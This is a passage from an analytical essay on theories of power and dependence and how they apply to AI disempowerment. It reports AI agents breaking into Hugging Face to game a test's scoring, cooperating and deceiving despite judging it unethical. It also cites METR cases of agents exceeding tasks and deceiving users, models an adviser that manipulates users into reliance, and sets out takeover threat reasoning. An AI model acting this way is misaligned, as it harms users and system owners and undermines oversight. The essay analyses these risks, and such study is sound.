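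Luck replies that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with people and they could not stop it. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject part of the argument, and Luck rejects the assumption that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a corrupt future humanity that is about to attack every advanced alien civilisation. A friendly AI that could act against people's wishes would prevent this, and Luck thinks such an AI would be better than one that could not. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because raising them without it would mean giving up more important things, such as intimacy.

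Luck accepts that the AI would dominate people and make them less free, but thinks this could be worth it. His example assumes that the AI judges correctly. If it were wrong, people who could not stop it would have no remedy.

The example of parents also shows a gap in the original argument. Pettit and Luck call power domination if it is uncontrolled, while Bales calls it domination only if it is illegitimate. If parents' uncontrolled power over small children is legitimate, it is not domination in Bales's sense, and it does not disempower the children just by existing.

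Bales still thinks it fairly clear that very capable AI systems would dominate people even without using their power, if they controlled military and economic systems and could ignore people's interests. He accepts that the AI systems might set up institutions to limit what each of them can do to people, but thinks this is unlikely if they do not care about human flourishing.

### Capability under checks

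Most capable people are restrained by more than their own goodwill. The farmhand's employer may be ten times as rich as the woman next door, but she doesn't have to fear him if the courts would stop him from taking her land. Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which protect people from a disease whether or not those people know they have them. If the laws work, the employer can be very capable without dominating his neighbour.

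Whether a check makes him less capable depends on how it works. Suppose he can confine the farmhand by locking a gate. If a court takes away his key, he can no longer do it. If the court would instead fine him £5,000, he can still lock her in, but he can't also keep the money. If he only has to explain himself afterwards to a magistrate who cannot punish him, he can still do everything he could before.

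Pettit would probably not count the magistrate's questions as a check. Simpson quotes Pettit's requirement that a check remove the option of interfering, replace it with a different one or keep it from being a live option. Making people answer for how they use their power meets this requirement only if it also changes what they can do. But the employer loses very little general capability. He can still plough, build and trade as before, and has lost only the ability to do certain things to other people with impunity.

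A check may also protect some people and not others. Lazar points out that if the people who deploy an automated system effectively control it, they are the ones with the power. A company's ability to switch off its AI system doesn't give its customers a check on the company.

Checks can weaken as capability grows. A £5,000 fine would cost an employer half his wealth if he had £10,000, but only 0.05 per cent if he had £10 million. Courts could set fines in proportion to wealth, but a rich employer can also hire better lawyers or fund the campaigns of politicians who will change the law.

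Force has a similar limit. Suppose a hundred people have one unit of strength each, and they can stop another person only if their combined strength is greater than his. If he has 10 units, any eleven of them can stop him. If he has 90, at least ninety-one have to act together, and by Lovett and Pettit's account they are able to do so only if they can count on one another. If he has 100 or more, they cannot stop him and have to rely on his goodwill, like the neighbours of Kramer's giant.

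Hobbes claimed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. If he was right, no human being is ever too strong for others to restrain. Simpson uses Hobbes's point to argue that everyone is under domination, but it also helps to explain how people can keep one another in check. Sparrow fears that a superintelligent AI would be too capable for people to keep in check.

However, people do not always need strength to restrain someone. A rich employer can do so much partly because farmhands bring in his harvest, clerks keep his accounts and police officers guard his property. As long as he needs them, they can restrain him by refusing to work.

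## Becoming independent of others

The employer may stop needing his harvest workers. Suppose he buys a combine harvester that he and one driver can run. A strike in August would then hardly trouble him. The workers have lost the power over him that came from his need for them, even though they can work as well as ever and he hasn't taken anything they use, put anything in their way or threatened anybody.

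Sometimes nobody should regret such a loss. If Nora, in Ibsen's play, trained as a bookkeeper and the law let her keep her wages, she could afford to leave Torvald, which would reduce his power over her by ending his domination.

### Power as another's dependence

Emerson (1962) built a theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He thought that calling someone powerful means little unless we add over whom, since a person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. In his theory, A depends on B more if A badly wants something that B can provide or withhold, and less if A can easily get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere also matters, so a worker with a job offer in the next town depends less on her present employer if the bus fare is low.

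Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He then equated each party's power with the other's dependence:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson held that two people can each have a great deal of power over the other, and he denied Hobbes's claim in *The Elements of Law* that equal powers cancel out. Two old friends who would do almost anything for each other have far more power over each other than two casual acquaintances do, though power is balanced in both pairs. Emerson called the difference between the two parties' power the *power advantage*, which is close to what Hobbes meant by power in that book.

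In Emerson's main example, two children, A and B, have nobody else to play with, so they take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why. B would more often find A unavailable, and would agree to more of A's suggestions when they did play.

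B can still do everything he could already do on his own. He has lost some of his ability to get A to play the games he likes, and when A is out with C, he has no one to play with. A's new independence therefore reduces B's power over A, but it reduces B's other abilities only where they depended on A.

B can respond by losing interest in playing with others, making friends of his own, flattering A so that A values his company more, or joining with C so that A has to deal with both of them together. Emerson saw workers forming unions as an example of this last response. B might also learn to enjoy A's games. Emerson considered this a different kind of change, because A's present demands would hurt less but A could still make new ones.

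In *On power and empowerment*, Pratto (2015) argues that research in this tradition has mostly compared the parties' power and neglected whether either can meet its own needs. Two castaways who depend equally on each other have equal power over each other, even if both are starving. Pratto defines empowerment as being able to achieve one's goals, which depends on a person's capacities and on what their surroundings offer. By this standard, whether the farmhands are worse off depends on whether they can still earn a living, not just on how their power compares with their employer's.

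### Dividing the gains

A bargaining example shows how much one party can lose when another becomes independent. Anna grows grapes and Bruno owns a wine press. Together they can make wine worth £100. If they don't work together, Anna can sell her grapes for £20 and Bruno can earn £20 by pressing apples. These are their *outside options*.

Working together, they make £60 more than the £40 they could make separately. If they split this surplus equally, each gets £20 plus half of £60, or £50. *Network Bargaining* (2009) explains that most bargaining theories divide money according to what each party gains over its outside option. The simplest version splits the total gain equally.

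Anna then learns to make raisins, and can earn £80 from her grapes without Bruno. The wine is still worth only £100, so there is no longer any surplus to split. Anna gets £80 and Bruno gets £20. Bruno has lost the £30 he used to get because she needed him, even though she hasn't touched his press or his apples.

Suppose instead that Anna learns to grow better grapes, which sell for £80 on their own and make wine worth £180. The surplus is now £80, so Anna gets £120 and Bruno gets £60.

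| | Value of the wine | Anna's outside option | Bruno's outside option | Anna gets | Bruno gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £100 | £20 | £20 | £50 | £50 |
| Anna learns to make raisins | £100 | £80 | £20 | £80 | £20 |
| Anna learns to grow better grapes | £180 | £80 | £20 | £120 | £60 |

Bruno gets (J − a + b)/2, where J is the value of the wine, a is Anna's outside option and b is Bruno's. He loses money when Anna's outside option rises by more than the wine's value does, and gains when it rises by less. Anna's outside option rose by £60 in both cases, so Bruno would have broken even if the wine's value had also risen by £60, to £160.

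His loss also has a limit. If Anna could earn £90 from raisins, she would stop making wine, but Bruno could still earn £20 from apples. Further improvements in her raisins would not reduce his earnings further, because he would no longer get anything through her.

Some theorists prefer a rule under which an outside option matters only if it is better than half the total. Under this rule, Bruno would still fall to £20 when Anna learned to make raisins, but with the better grapes they would get £90 each. If Anna's raisins earned only £45, Bruno would lose nothing, whereas splitting the surplus equally would cut his income to £37.50. Anna's independence can cost Bruno money under both rules, but she needs a better outside option for that to happen under this one.

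It is debatable whether Bruno has lost power-to. His abilities and his press are unchanged, but his income has fallen from £50 to £20, so he can no longer buy some things he could buy last year. In Morriss's terms, he has lost an ableness, though he may have no grounds for complaint, since Anna never owed him her grapes.

### Experiments on exchange

Sociologists have tested these ideas in the laboratory for decades. In the standard design, researchers decide who may deal with whom, and participants bargain over how to divide a fixed sum. A pair that doesn't agree in time gets nothing.

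Karen Cook and Emerson ran an early experiment of this kind in 1978, described in *Social Exchange Networks*, a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel. Everyone had the same number of possible partners. When all deals were equally valuable, differences in earnings shrank almost to nothing as people kept trading. In other networks, deals with one central person were worth more than deals among the rest. The rest therefore had poorer alternatives, and the central person kept earning more than they did.

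In 1984 Cook and Gillmore studied groups of one strong and two weak participants and let the weak ones form a coalition. They did so more often when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition then got almost as much as the strong participant. This fits Emerson's prediction that weak parties will combine.

The number of partners someone has can be a poor guide to their power. Imagine five people in a row, each of whom can make one deal, and only with a neighbour. The person in the middle has two possible partners, but each of those partners can instead deal with the person at the end of the row, who has no other option. The middle person and the two at the ends are therefore competing for two partners. One of the three will be left without a deal, so the middle person is about as weak as the people at the ends.

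*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger experiment in which 36 people played 54 one-minute games. Any two linked players could share $2 if they agreed how to divide it, but each player could close only a limited number of deals. The players closed 1,271 deals and split the money equally in 423 of them. The average split was about 60 to 40.

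Players with more possible partners tended to get larger shares. In the networks designed to test this, the correlation between number of partners and share was 0.59 when everyone could close only one deal. In an earlier session with no limit on deals, 82 per cent of the splits were equal. Nobody in that session had to turn one partner down to deal with another, so alternatives gave players little bargaining power.

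In one network, being able to make more deals also gave players less power over each partner, while letting them earn more. Everyone had four possible partners, but half the players were limited to one deal and the other half to three. When the two kinds of player dealt with each other, those with one deal to make got 57 per cent on average. They could be choosy because they needed only one of their four partners. But a player who closed three deals at 43 per cent would still earn more than twice as much in total.

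In another network, two groups of three players had positions that looked identical on their screens. They had the same number of partners, and those partners had the same number of links. But the partners of one group could instead deal with people who had no other partners. Players in that group averaged 35 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in the other. This comparison rests on only three short games, but it suggests that people can lose bargaining power when relationships between other people change, even if they can't see the change.

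People did not use their advantages as fully as the theory predicted. When someone can choose between two people who have no other partner, those two should in theory undercut each other until one accepts almost nothing. In the networks where Chakraborty and colleagues checked this, the theory predicted at least 30 deals in which one side took about 98 per cent, but only six deals were that unequal. Players also left 7.9 per cent of the available money unclaimed, and pairs could still have shared more than half of that if they had agreed. Someone who is easy to replace may therefore keep some power by being willing to refuse an insulting offer.

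Emerson's followers turned his ideas into a formula for predicting exactly who gets what, but it has not done well. Neuhofer and colleagues report that it came ninth when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008. The winning theory, which Willer had helped to develop, also predicts that people get less if others are more likely to leave them out. The low ranking therefore counts mainly against the formula, and much less against the idea that people who can easily go elsewhere get better terms.

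The effect may be weaker when people do each other favours without agreeing terms first, as neighbours often do. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi predicted that people would use their power less in such exchanges, and their experiment partly supported this prediction (*Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, 1999).

In most of these experiments, people gained leverage from having other partners. Unlike Anna and the employer, nobody learned to do without partners altogether, and a player who made no deals earned nothing. The results support Emerson's claim about alternatives, but they apply to self-sufficiency only if being able to do something yourself works like having someone else to do it for you.

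### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers who will obey. If AI systems do more and more of this work at lower cost, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

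This can happen without any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps its human staff will have higher costs than a rival that replaces them, and may go out of business. A government may fear falling behind its neighbours if it refuses to automate. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it, even if almost nobody wants the overall result. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that have grown rich through automation can lobby for laws that let them automate more.

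Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 it spends by taxing people's work. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If companies run by AI systems later supply £95 of every £100, the same strike would cost it at most £5. Even if citizens are richer and striking is still legal, they have lost most of their power over the government.

This part of the argument follows fairly directly from Emerson's theory. Kulveit and colleagues also think people could become unable to meet their basic needs or influence their future, perhaps irreversibly. That follows only if people have few other ways to protect themselves. Bruno could always go back to pressing apples, but people whose labour nobody wants may not be able to support themselves if AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

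Economists might object that even if machines are better at everything, they can't do everything at once, so it can be profitable to leave some work to people. This principle, comparative advantage, gives a reason to expect jobs but doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour of machine time costs £10 and produces 50 meals, while a person can cook two meals an hour. An employer who can rent as many machines as he likes has no reason to pay the cook more than 40p an hour. The cook could earn more if machine time were scarce and expensive, or if diners were willing to pay more for human cooking.

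Emerson's theory allows for the second possibility, because dependence also comes from what people want. A patient may want a human nurse, and parents may want a human teacher for their child. As long as the people with money and authority want this kind of care and teaching, they will depend on other people to provide it. It is less clear that this would give nurses and teachers much influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes.

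People also have protections that don't depend on their work. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet many live comfortably because they own property, draw pensions and vote. Citizens who own shares in the automated companies can gain from the automation that makes their labour unnecessary. A government that has to win elections depends on voters even if it doesn't need workers.

Voting and property rights protect people only if someone enforces them. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and at present many of them might refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed him, he would need fewer people to cooperate. These rights could still protect people, but others would have one less reason to respect them.

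People would have some power over AI systems that cared about human welfare. A hunger striker, for example, has power only over those who care whether he lives. But an AI system may be loyal only to its owner. Even if every company had a perfectly obedient AI system, each could still replace its staff to keep up with its rivals.

People might also see the danger and act together, for example by taxing automated production and sharing the proceeds. Emerson expected weaker parties to form coalitions of this kind. But an effective coalition needs something to withhold, such as labour, taxes or votes. Citizens would therefore be better able to negotiate such an arrangement while their work was still needed than after machines had replaced it.

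### Depending on an adviser

Conversely, a person can come to rely on an AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later, she follows them turn by turn and could not find the way on her own.

In the model, ε is the fraction of the person's choices in which she follows the advice. It changes after each exchange:

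new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly her reliance fades, and η is how much the latest message strengthens it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The last term shrinks as ε approaches 1, because someone who already follows most advice can't become much more reliant.

The adviser's objective is to maximize her approval. In each round it can send the most helpful answer, or one that is slightly less helpful but builds reliance. The second kind gets somewhat less approval now, but a person who relies on the adviser gives it higher ratings later.

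In the paper's numerical example, the adviser loses 0.1 units of approval by sending a message that builds reliance. If ε starts at zero, the message raises it to 0.01, which gives the adviser an extra 0.01 units in every later round. Approval counts for 5 per cent less with each round of delay. If the adviser's memory is wiped and the person's reliance returns to zero after 15 rounds, the adviser gains back about 0.097 units, which is less than it lost. Sending the message becomes worthwhile if the wipe comes after 16 rounds, because the adviser then gains back about 0.102 units.

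If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then to give only helpful answers. In the example, the person wants to do a difficult task, but the advice can steer her towards an easier one. After those 64 rounds, she can be sure of doing the difficult task only about 53 per cent of the time, down from every time at the start, though nobody has restricted her and her goals haven't changed.

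A test before release would not prevent this. Suppose a developer checks that no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes because she follows advice only that often, but her reliance keeps rising. A fixed limit on reliance works better. If something outside the conversation kept her reliance, ε, below 0.2, she could still be sure of doing the difficult task at least 80 per cent of the time. Regular memory wipes can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but they don't protect someone who trusts it completely from the start. Neither measure reverses what she has already done on bad advice, and both can make a good adviser less useful.

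These figures are for a worst-case adviser. With a good one, she may achieve more than she did alone, and this gain counts in her favour in the paper's overall measure of disempowerment. Her reliance then makes her more vulnerable but also lets her do more in practice, as it did for the farmer who hired her neighbour's tractor.

The model also leaves out some of the ways people use advice. The person either follows it or does what she would have done anyway. She can't infer from an odd turn in the suggested route that there must be traffic ahead, and then choose a third route. The model also has only one adviser. A person can regularly follow a source's advice without depending on it in Emerson's sense. A tourist may eat at every restaurant her guidebook recommends, but the guidebook's publisher has little power over her if the shop sells ten others.

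A person becomes dependent on a provider, in Emerson's sense, if she has no other way to get what it provides, and this can happen because her own skills fade. The paper mentions this danger but does not model it. Suppose a driver's trips are worth £100 a month to her with a navigation service and £60 without it, and she and the company that sells it split the £40 gain equally. She pays £20 and keeps £80. After some years she has forgotten the roads, and her trips would be worth only £20 without the service. The gain is now £80, so she pays £40 and keeps £60, although the service has not improved.

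## Would powerful AI systems disempower people?

Researchers worry that power would be useful to an AI system whatever its purpose. Few worry that somebody will build a system that seeks power for its own sake. A system that designs batteries, one that forecasts the weather and one that plays chess could all do better with more computing time, money and information, and none of them could do anything once switched off.

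This is the idea behind instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. The means they proposed include survival, resources, information, self-improvement and keeping one's present goals. A system whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because there would probably be fewer paperclips if they did.

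Bales takes his definition of power from Joe Carlsmith, who described it in 2021 as, roughly, whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". This is power-to, specifically general capability. If the battery system built itself a solar plant in a desert that nobody used, it would gain power in Carlsmith's sense without anyone else necessarily losing any. Anyone who predicts that people will lose power therefore has to give a further argument, and can't just switch to the other meaning of the word, power over others.

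### What kind of power would be useful?

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) think that even power-to is too broad a category. They use *resource control* for the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. An agent has *goal robust* power if it is well placed to achieve one particular goal even if things go wrong. If two travellers take the same bus to the airport, and only one could afford a taxi if the bus broke down, she has more goal robust power. An agent has *goal agnostic* power if it is well placed to achieve many different goals, which is what matters to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants. Carlsmith's definition is closest to goal agnostic power.

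Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable agent with a distant goal to seek robustness. But people mainly have reason to fear resource control, and an agent can often become robust without it. A great mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars but might not give up years of mathematics to earn it. Being president helps someone who wants to cut carbon emissions but hinders someone who wants to play professional baseball. An AI system that calculates the digits of π might do better to preserve a healthy economy that makes chips and improves their design than to seize the world's chip factories.

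In other circumstances the same system might do best by taking over, for instance if people threatened to destroy it or it needed huge amounts of a material people also need. Levinstein and Rushing therefore think nobody should be very confident either way. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Their examples depend partly on human limits. The mathematician has to choose between proving theorems and earning money because she has one lifetime and can do only one thing at a time. A system that can run thousands of copies of itself could have some copies earn money while the rest did mathematics, so it would give up much less by seeking resources.

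### How far the thesis holds

Tarsney tests the thesis mathematically. In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and each lottery assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. The agent is virtually certain to choose that position if the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might when an agent gets more money or energy.

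In most real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome but one is sure to get something it likes in the first position, and has an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. We therefore can't predict which position such agents would tend to choose without knowing how many of the outcomes they like.

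This problem disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. No other position could serve an agent's goals better, whatever those goals are. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is most informative about systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less informative about systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and takes resources.

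Whether an AI system has reason to attempt a takeover also depends on how well it would do by leaving people in charge. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 100 by how well they serve the system's goals, and the expected score is 60 if it leaves people in charge, 90 if it takes over, and 0 if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two thirds. If the expected score with people in charge were 85, the chance would have to be above 94 per cent.

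Gaining general capability does not necessarily reduce other people's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they instead wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others could not prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when agents with many different goals would find it useful to disempower others.

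### From useful to catastrophic

Carlsmith's full argument about AI risk is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He argues that agents with the goals people want will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which will be a catastrophe.

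Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering people needs a very strong version of instrumental convergence. Even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that many intelligent agents would pursue it. Carlsmith's argument also requires that agents pursue power so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several goals may likewise pass up power that would serve one of them.

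People who believe the strong version often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects some errors like these to continue, but notes that many examples involve very simple systems. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, the model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that it could recognise a wrong when asked about it, but weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a difficult task.

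Thorstad also examines theorems by Turner and colleagues, which show that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most ways of shuffling its rewards among the possible states of the world. Being shut down leaves only one state, so under most of these reshufflings the agent does better by avoiding it.

To show what is wrong with this way of counting, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could greatly reduce the danger just by offering agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but then we can't predict from the number of states whether it would resist shutdown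 either.

Moreover, the share of possible goals that would lead to catastrophe is not the probability of catastrophe, because some goals may be more likely than others. Suppose a man could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffle the values he places on these four acts, he prefers a crime in three quarters of the arrangements. But his upbringing made some arrangements far more likely than others, so his chance of being decent wasn't one in four. Training could do the same for an AI system. Because of this objection, we can't predict catastrophe from the mathematics alone, but we still need to know how well developers can choose a system's goals.

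### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales instead assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power and will not care about human flourishing, and asks what people would then lose. He considers three losses.

The first is *domination*. Like Sparrow, Bales thinks very capable systems could control people, so he focuses on whether they would. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to make a good life for themselves, for instance by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

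People could suffer one of these losses without the others. If AI systems kept everybody housed, fed and free to see their friends, but made every major decision about the future, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. A human dictator could starve most of the population without disenfranchising humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

A system that wants power-to might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Neither would necessarily harm people very much. A rich system could pay people good wages for their work, which might increase what they can do. Under the stricter test that Bales favours, this would still be domination if the system was not using its power for their benefit. To protect itself, the system might only have to deny people a few dangerous technologies,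 as governments already do.

Whether a powerful AI system would disempower people depends a lot on whether its goals are *broadly scoped*, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. A trading system whose task is to advise on one trade within the next minute has a narrow goal, and it would gain little by controlling people. If its task is instead to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, it could always profit from another hour of everyone's work, and even a small act of interference would reduce how much it makes. If it pursued that broad goal as far as it could, it would have a reason to work people very hard, repress minor resistance and direct all of civilisation towards making money.

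Giving AI systems narrow goals may not fully protect people from disempowerment. Bales mentions that many systems with narrow goals could together have the same effect as one with a broad goal. If taking over were easy enough, a group of systems might also agree to do it and use the power they gained to pursue all their modest goals.

### The middle range

Both reasons for controlling people apply only to moderately capable systems. A weak system can't control anyone. A very strong one could do the work better itself, and people couldn't threaten it, so it would have little reason to control them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone".

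If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through a range where they can control people on a large scale and still have a reason to. Systems that improve beyond this range might lose that reason. But Bales thinks the range may not exist, because any system that could control people on a large scale might already be too capable to need their work or be threatened by their anger. A system above the range would not necessarily be safe for people, because it would have one less reason to avoid harming them. This is also the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

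Even within the range, a system might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. War is expensive and uncertain, and countries often gain more by trading with each other than by fighting. People could respond to force by trying to shut the system down, with help from whatever AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful systems, people could also ally with some against others.

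Bales cites research from 2008 that found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely. This fits Emerson's theory, since a country with many partners depends less on each one. Having several powerful AI systems could therefore help people by giving them possible allies, but could also harm them by giving each system other partners to trade with.

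Trade can be a form of power too. Critics have accused the IMF, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic deals to control poorer countries. An AI system could do something similar, but anyone who argues that this would disempower people has to explain how the deals would leave those people worse off, which is harder to show for deals than for force.

### Losses without control

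People could also lose power to a system that never tried to control them. If it had a broad goal, it might take the land, energy and materials they need. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the extreme version this way: "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales finds this chilling but points out that it rests on disputable assumptions, including a goal so broad that the system would never have enough resources.

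This kind of loss isn't limited to the middle range of capability. Clara's pump left Ned with less water although she had no use for his labour and no reason to fear him, and it would have done so however capable she was. Systems with modest goals would each take much less, but enough of them could still leave people short of resources.

Bales also imagines that AI systems spread through the Milky Way and leave Earth to people. The systems might do this out of a minimal concern for human beings, or because people kept weapons so destructive that taking Earth was not worth the risk. Everyone on Earth might live as well as before and govern themselves, but they would have no say in almost everything civilisation did.

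Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, which depends partly on how the word is defined. Humanity's share of power would have become tiny, but people's power to act on Earth might have grown. They would have lost the chance to settle the galaxy themselves only if they could have done it without these systems.

### The conditions in 2026

Bales's conclusion depends on ten claims, most of them about future AI systems and the world they will operate in. He doesn't think all ten have to be true for people to be radically disempowered, or that people certainly would be if all ten were true.

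| Claim | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems will be goal-driven | Strong evidence for it |
| Some of them will have broadly scoped goals | Little evidence for it so far |
| People will lack the control needed to make these goals good for human flourishing | Some evidence for it |
| The goals will give the systems a reason to seek power | Evidence for it on a small scale |
| Some systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks | Evidence for it in some tasks |
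| Goal-driven systems will outnumber people | Not yet true, but their numbers can grow fast |
| People will voluntarily hand them a lot of power | Some evidence for it |
| There is a middle range in which systems can control people and have a reason to | No direct evidence |
| Force will serve the systems better than cooperation | No direct evidence |
| The systems will gain power-to in ways that disempower others | Evidence for it on a small scale |

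Much of this evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

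The agents were trying to get a passing score, and access to another company's computers looked useful for that. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. It also reduced someone else's power, because Hugging Face lost some control over its own systems until it cut the agents off. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can pursue goals persistently and seek power as a means. But because passing a test is a narrow goal, the incident is poor evidence that they have the unlimited ambitions that Bales's worst outcomes mostly require.

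Two of METR's other findings complicate this. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest, so their own scores weren't their only goal. Agents also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The second finding weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers, since an agent that can tell right from wrong may still do wrong when it helps with the work. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, which may have made cheating more attractive than usual.

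Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, had assumed that the agents were after the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra compares the attack with the cheating that AI agents were known for six months earlier, and feels that it is more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover because of its scale and the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Cotra now fears that agents will keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within another six months.

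Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, so "more than half" is best read as an expression of alarm. Cotra also says that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people or to plan far ahead. On Bales's analysis, long-range ambition is one of the most important things they lacked. But agents could become much better at cooperating and hiding without it, and Hugging Face would have lost no less if the agents had been trying to conquer the world.

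METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone. METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. The cases show that people's control over agents is incomplete, but not how often it fails. They also do not show that these agents were indifferent to human flourishing, since someone who cheats in an examination may still care about other people.

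METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Developers can also create agents quickly. The test that led to the July incident started with tens of thousands of agents. That is far fewer than the number of people, but a company with enough computers can add thousands more in a day.

In 2024, before any of this happened, Bales called the arguments for the strongest claims speculative and guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably, partly because people would act to prevent it. The new evidence gives less reason to doubt that agents will be capable and hard to control. It does little to answer the questions about the middle range and about force, because no AI system has yet been able to choose between conquering people and trading with them.

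### People who gain power through AI

Bales sets aside the possibility that a group of people will use AI to seize power over everyone else. Lazar argues that AI systems already give some people more power over others. In one of his examples, a borrower misses a payment on a leased car. The lender once had to send debt collectors, who might fail, but now software can disable the car until the borrower pays. Suppose the lender used to act on three missed payments in ten and the software acts on all of them. The debt and the penalty may be no larger than before, but the threat is much more credible, which in Popitz's terms gives the lender more instrumental power.

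AI can also concentrate power. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Lazar says that in the past, people could influence bail decisions in many parts of the country at once only through legislatures and the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how smartphone apps could trace people's contacts. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar objects to who made the decision, not to the design itself. He thinks it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, which had little choice but to work with what the companies had built.

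The same technology can increase the power-to of people who have little of it. Lazar expects it to help mainly those who are already well off, because they have the best access, but he also thinks it could help people who cannot afford professional advice. If a tenant learns from a language model that her landlord has no legal right to evict her, he loses some of his power over her, but few people would count that against the model.

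Lazar thinks an AI system itself probably has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. The software that disables the car fails this test because it only applies the lender's rule, so the borrower is under the lender's power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face come much closer, since they were acting against OpenAI's intentions. Better control over AI systems would make such break-ins less likely, but it would not help the borrower, whose car stops because the software does what the lender wants.
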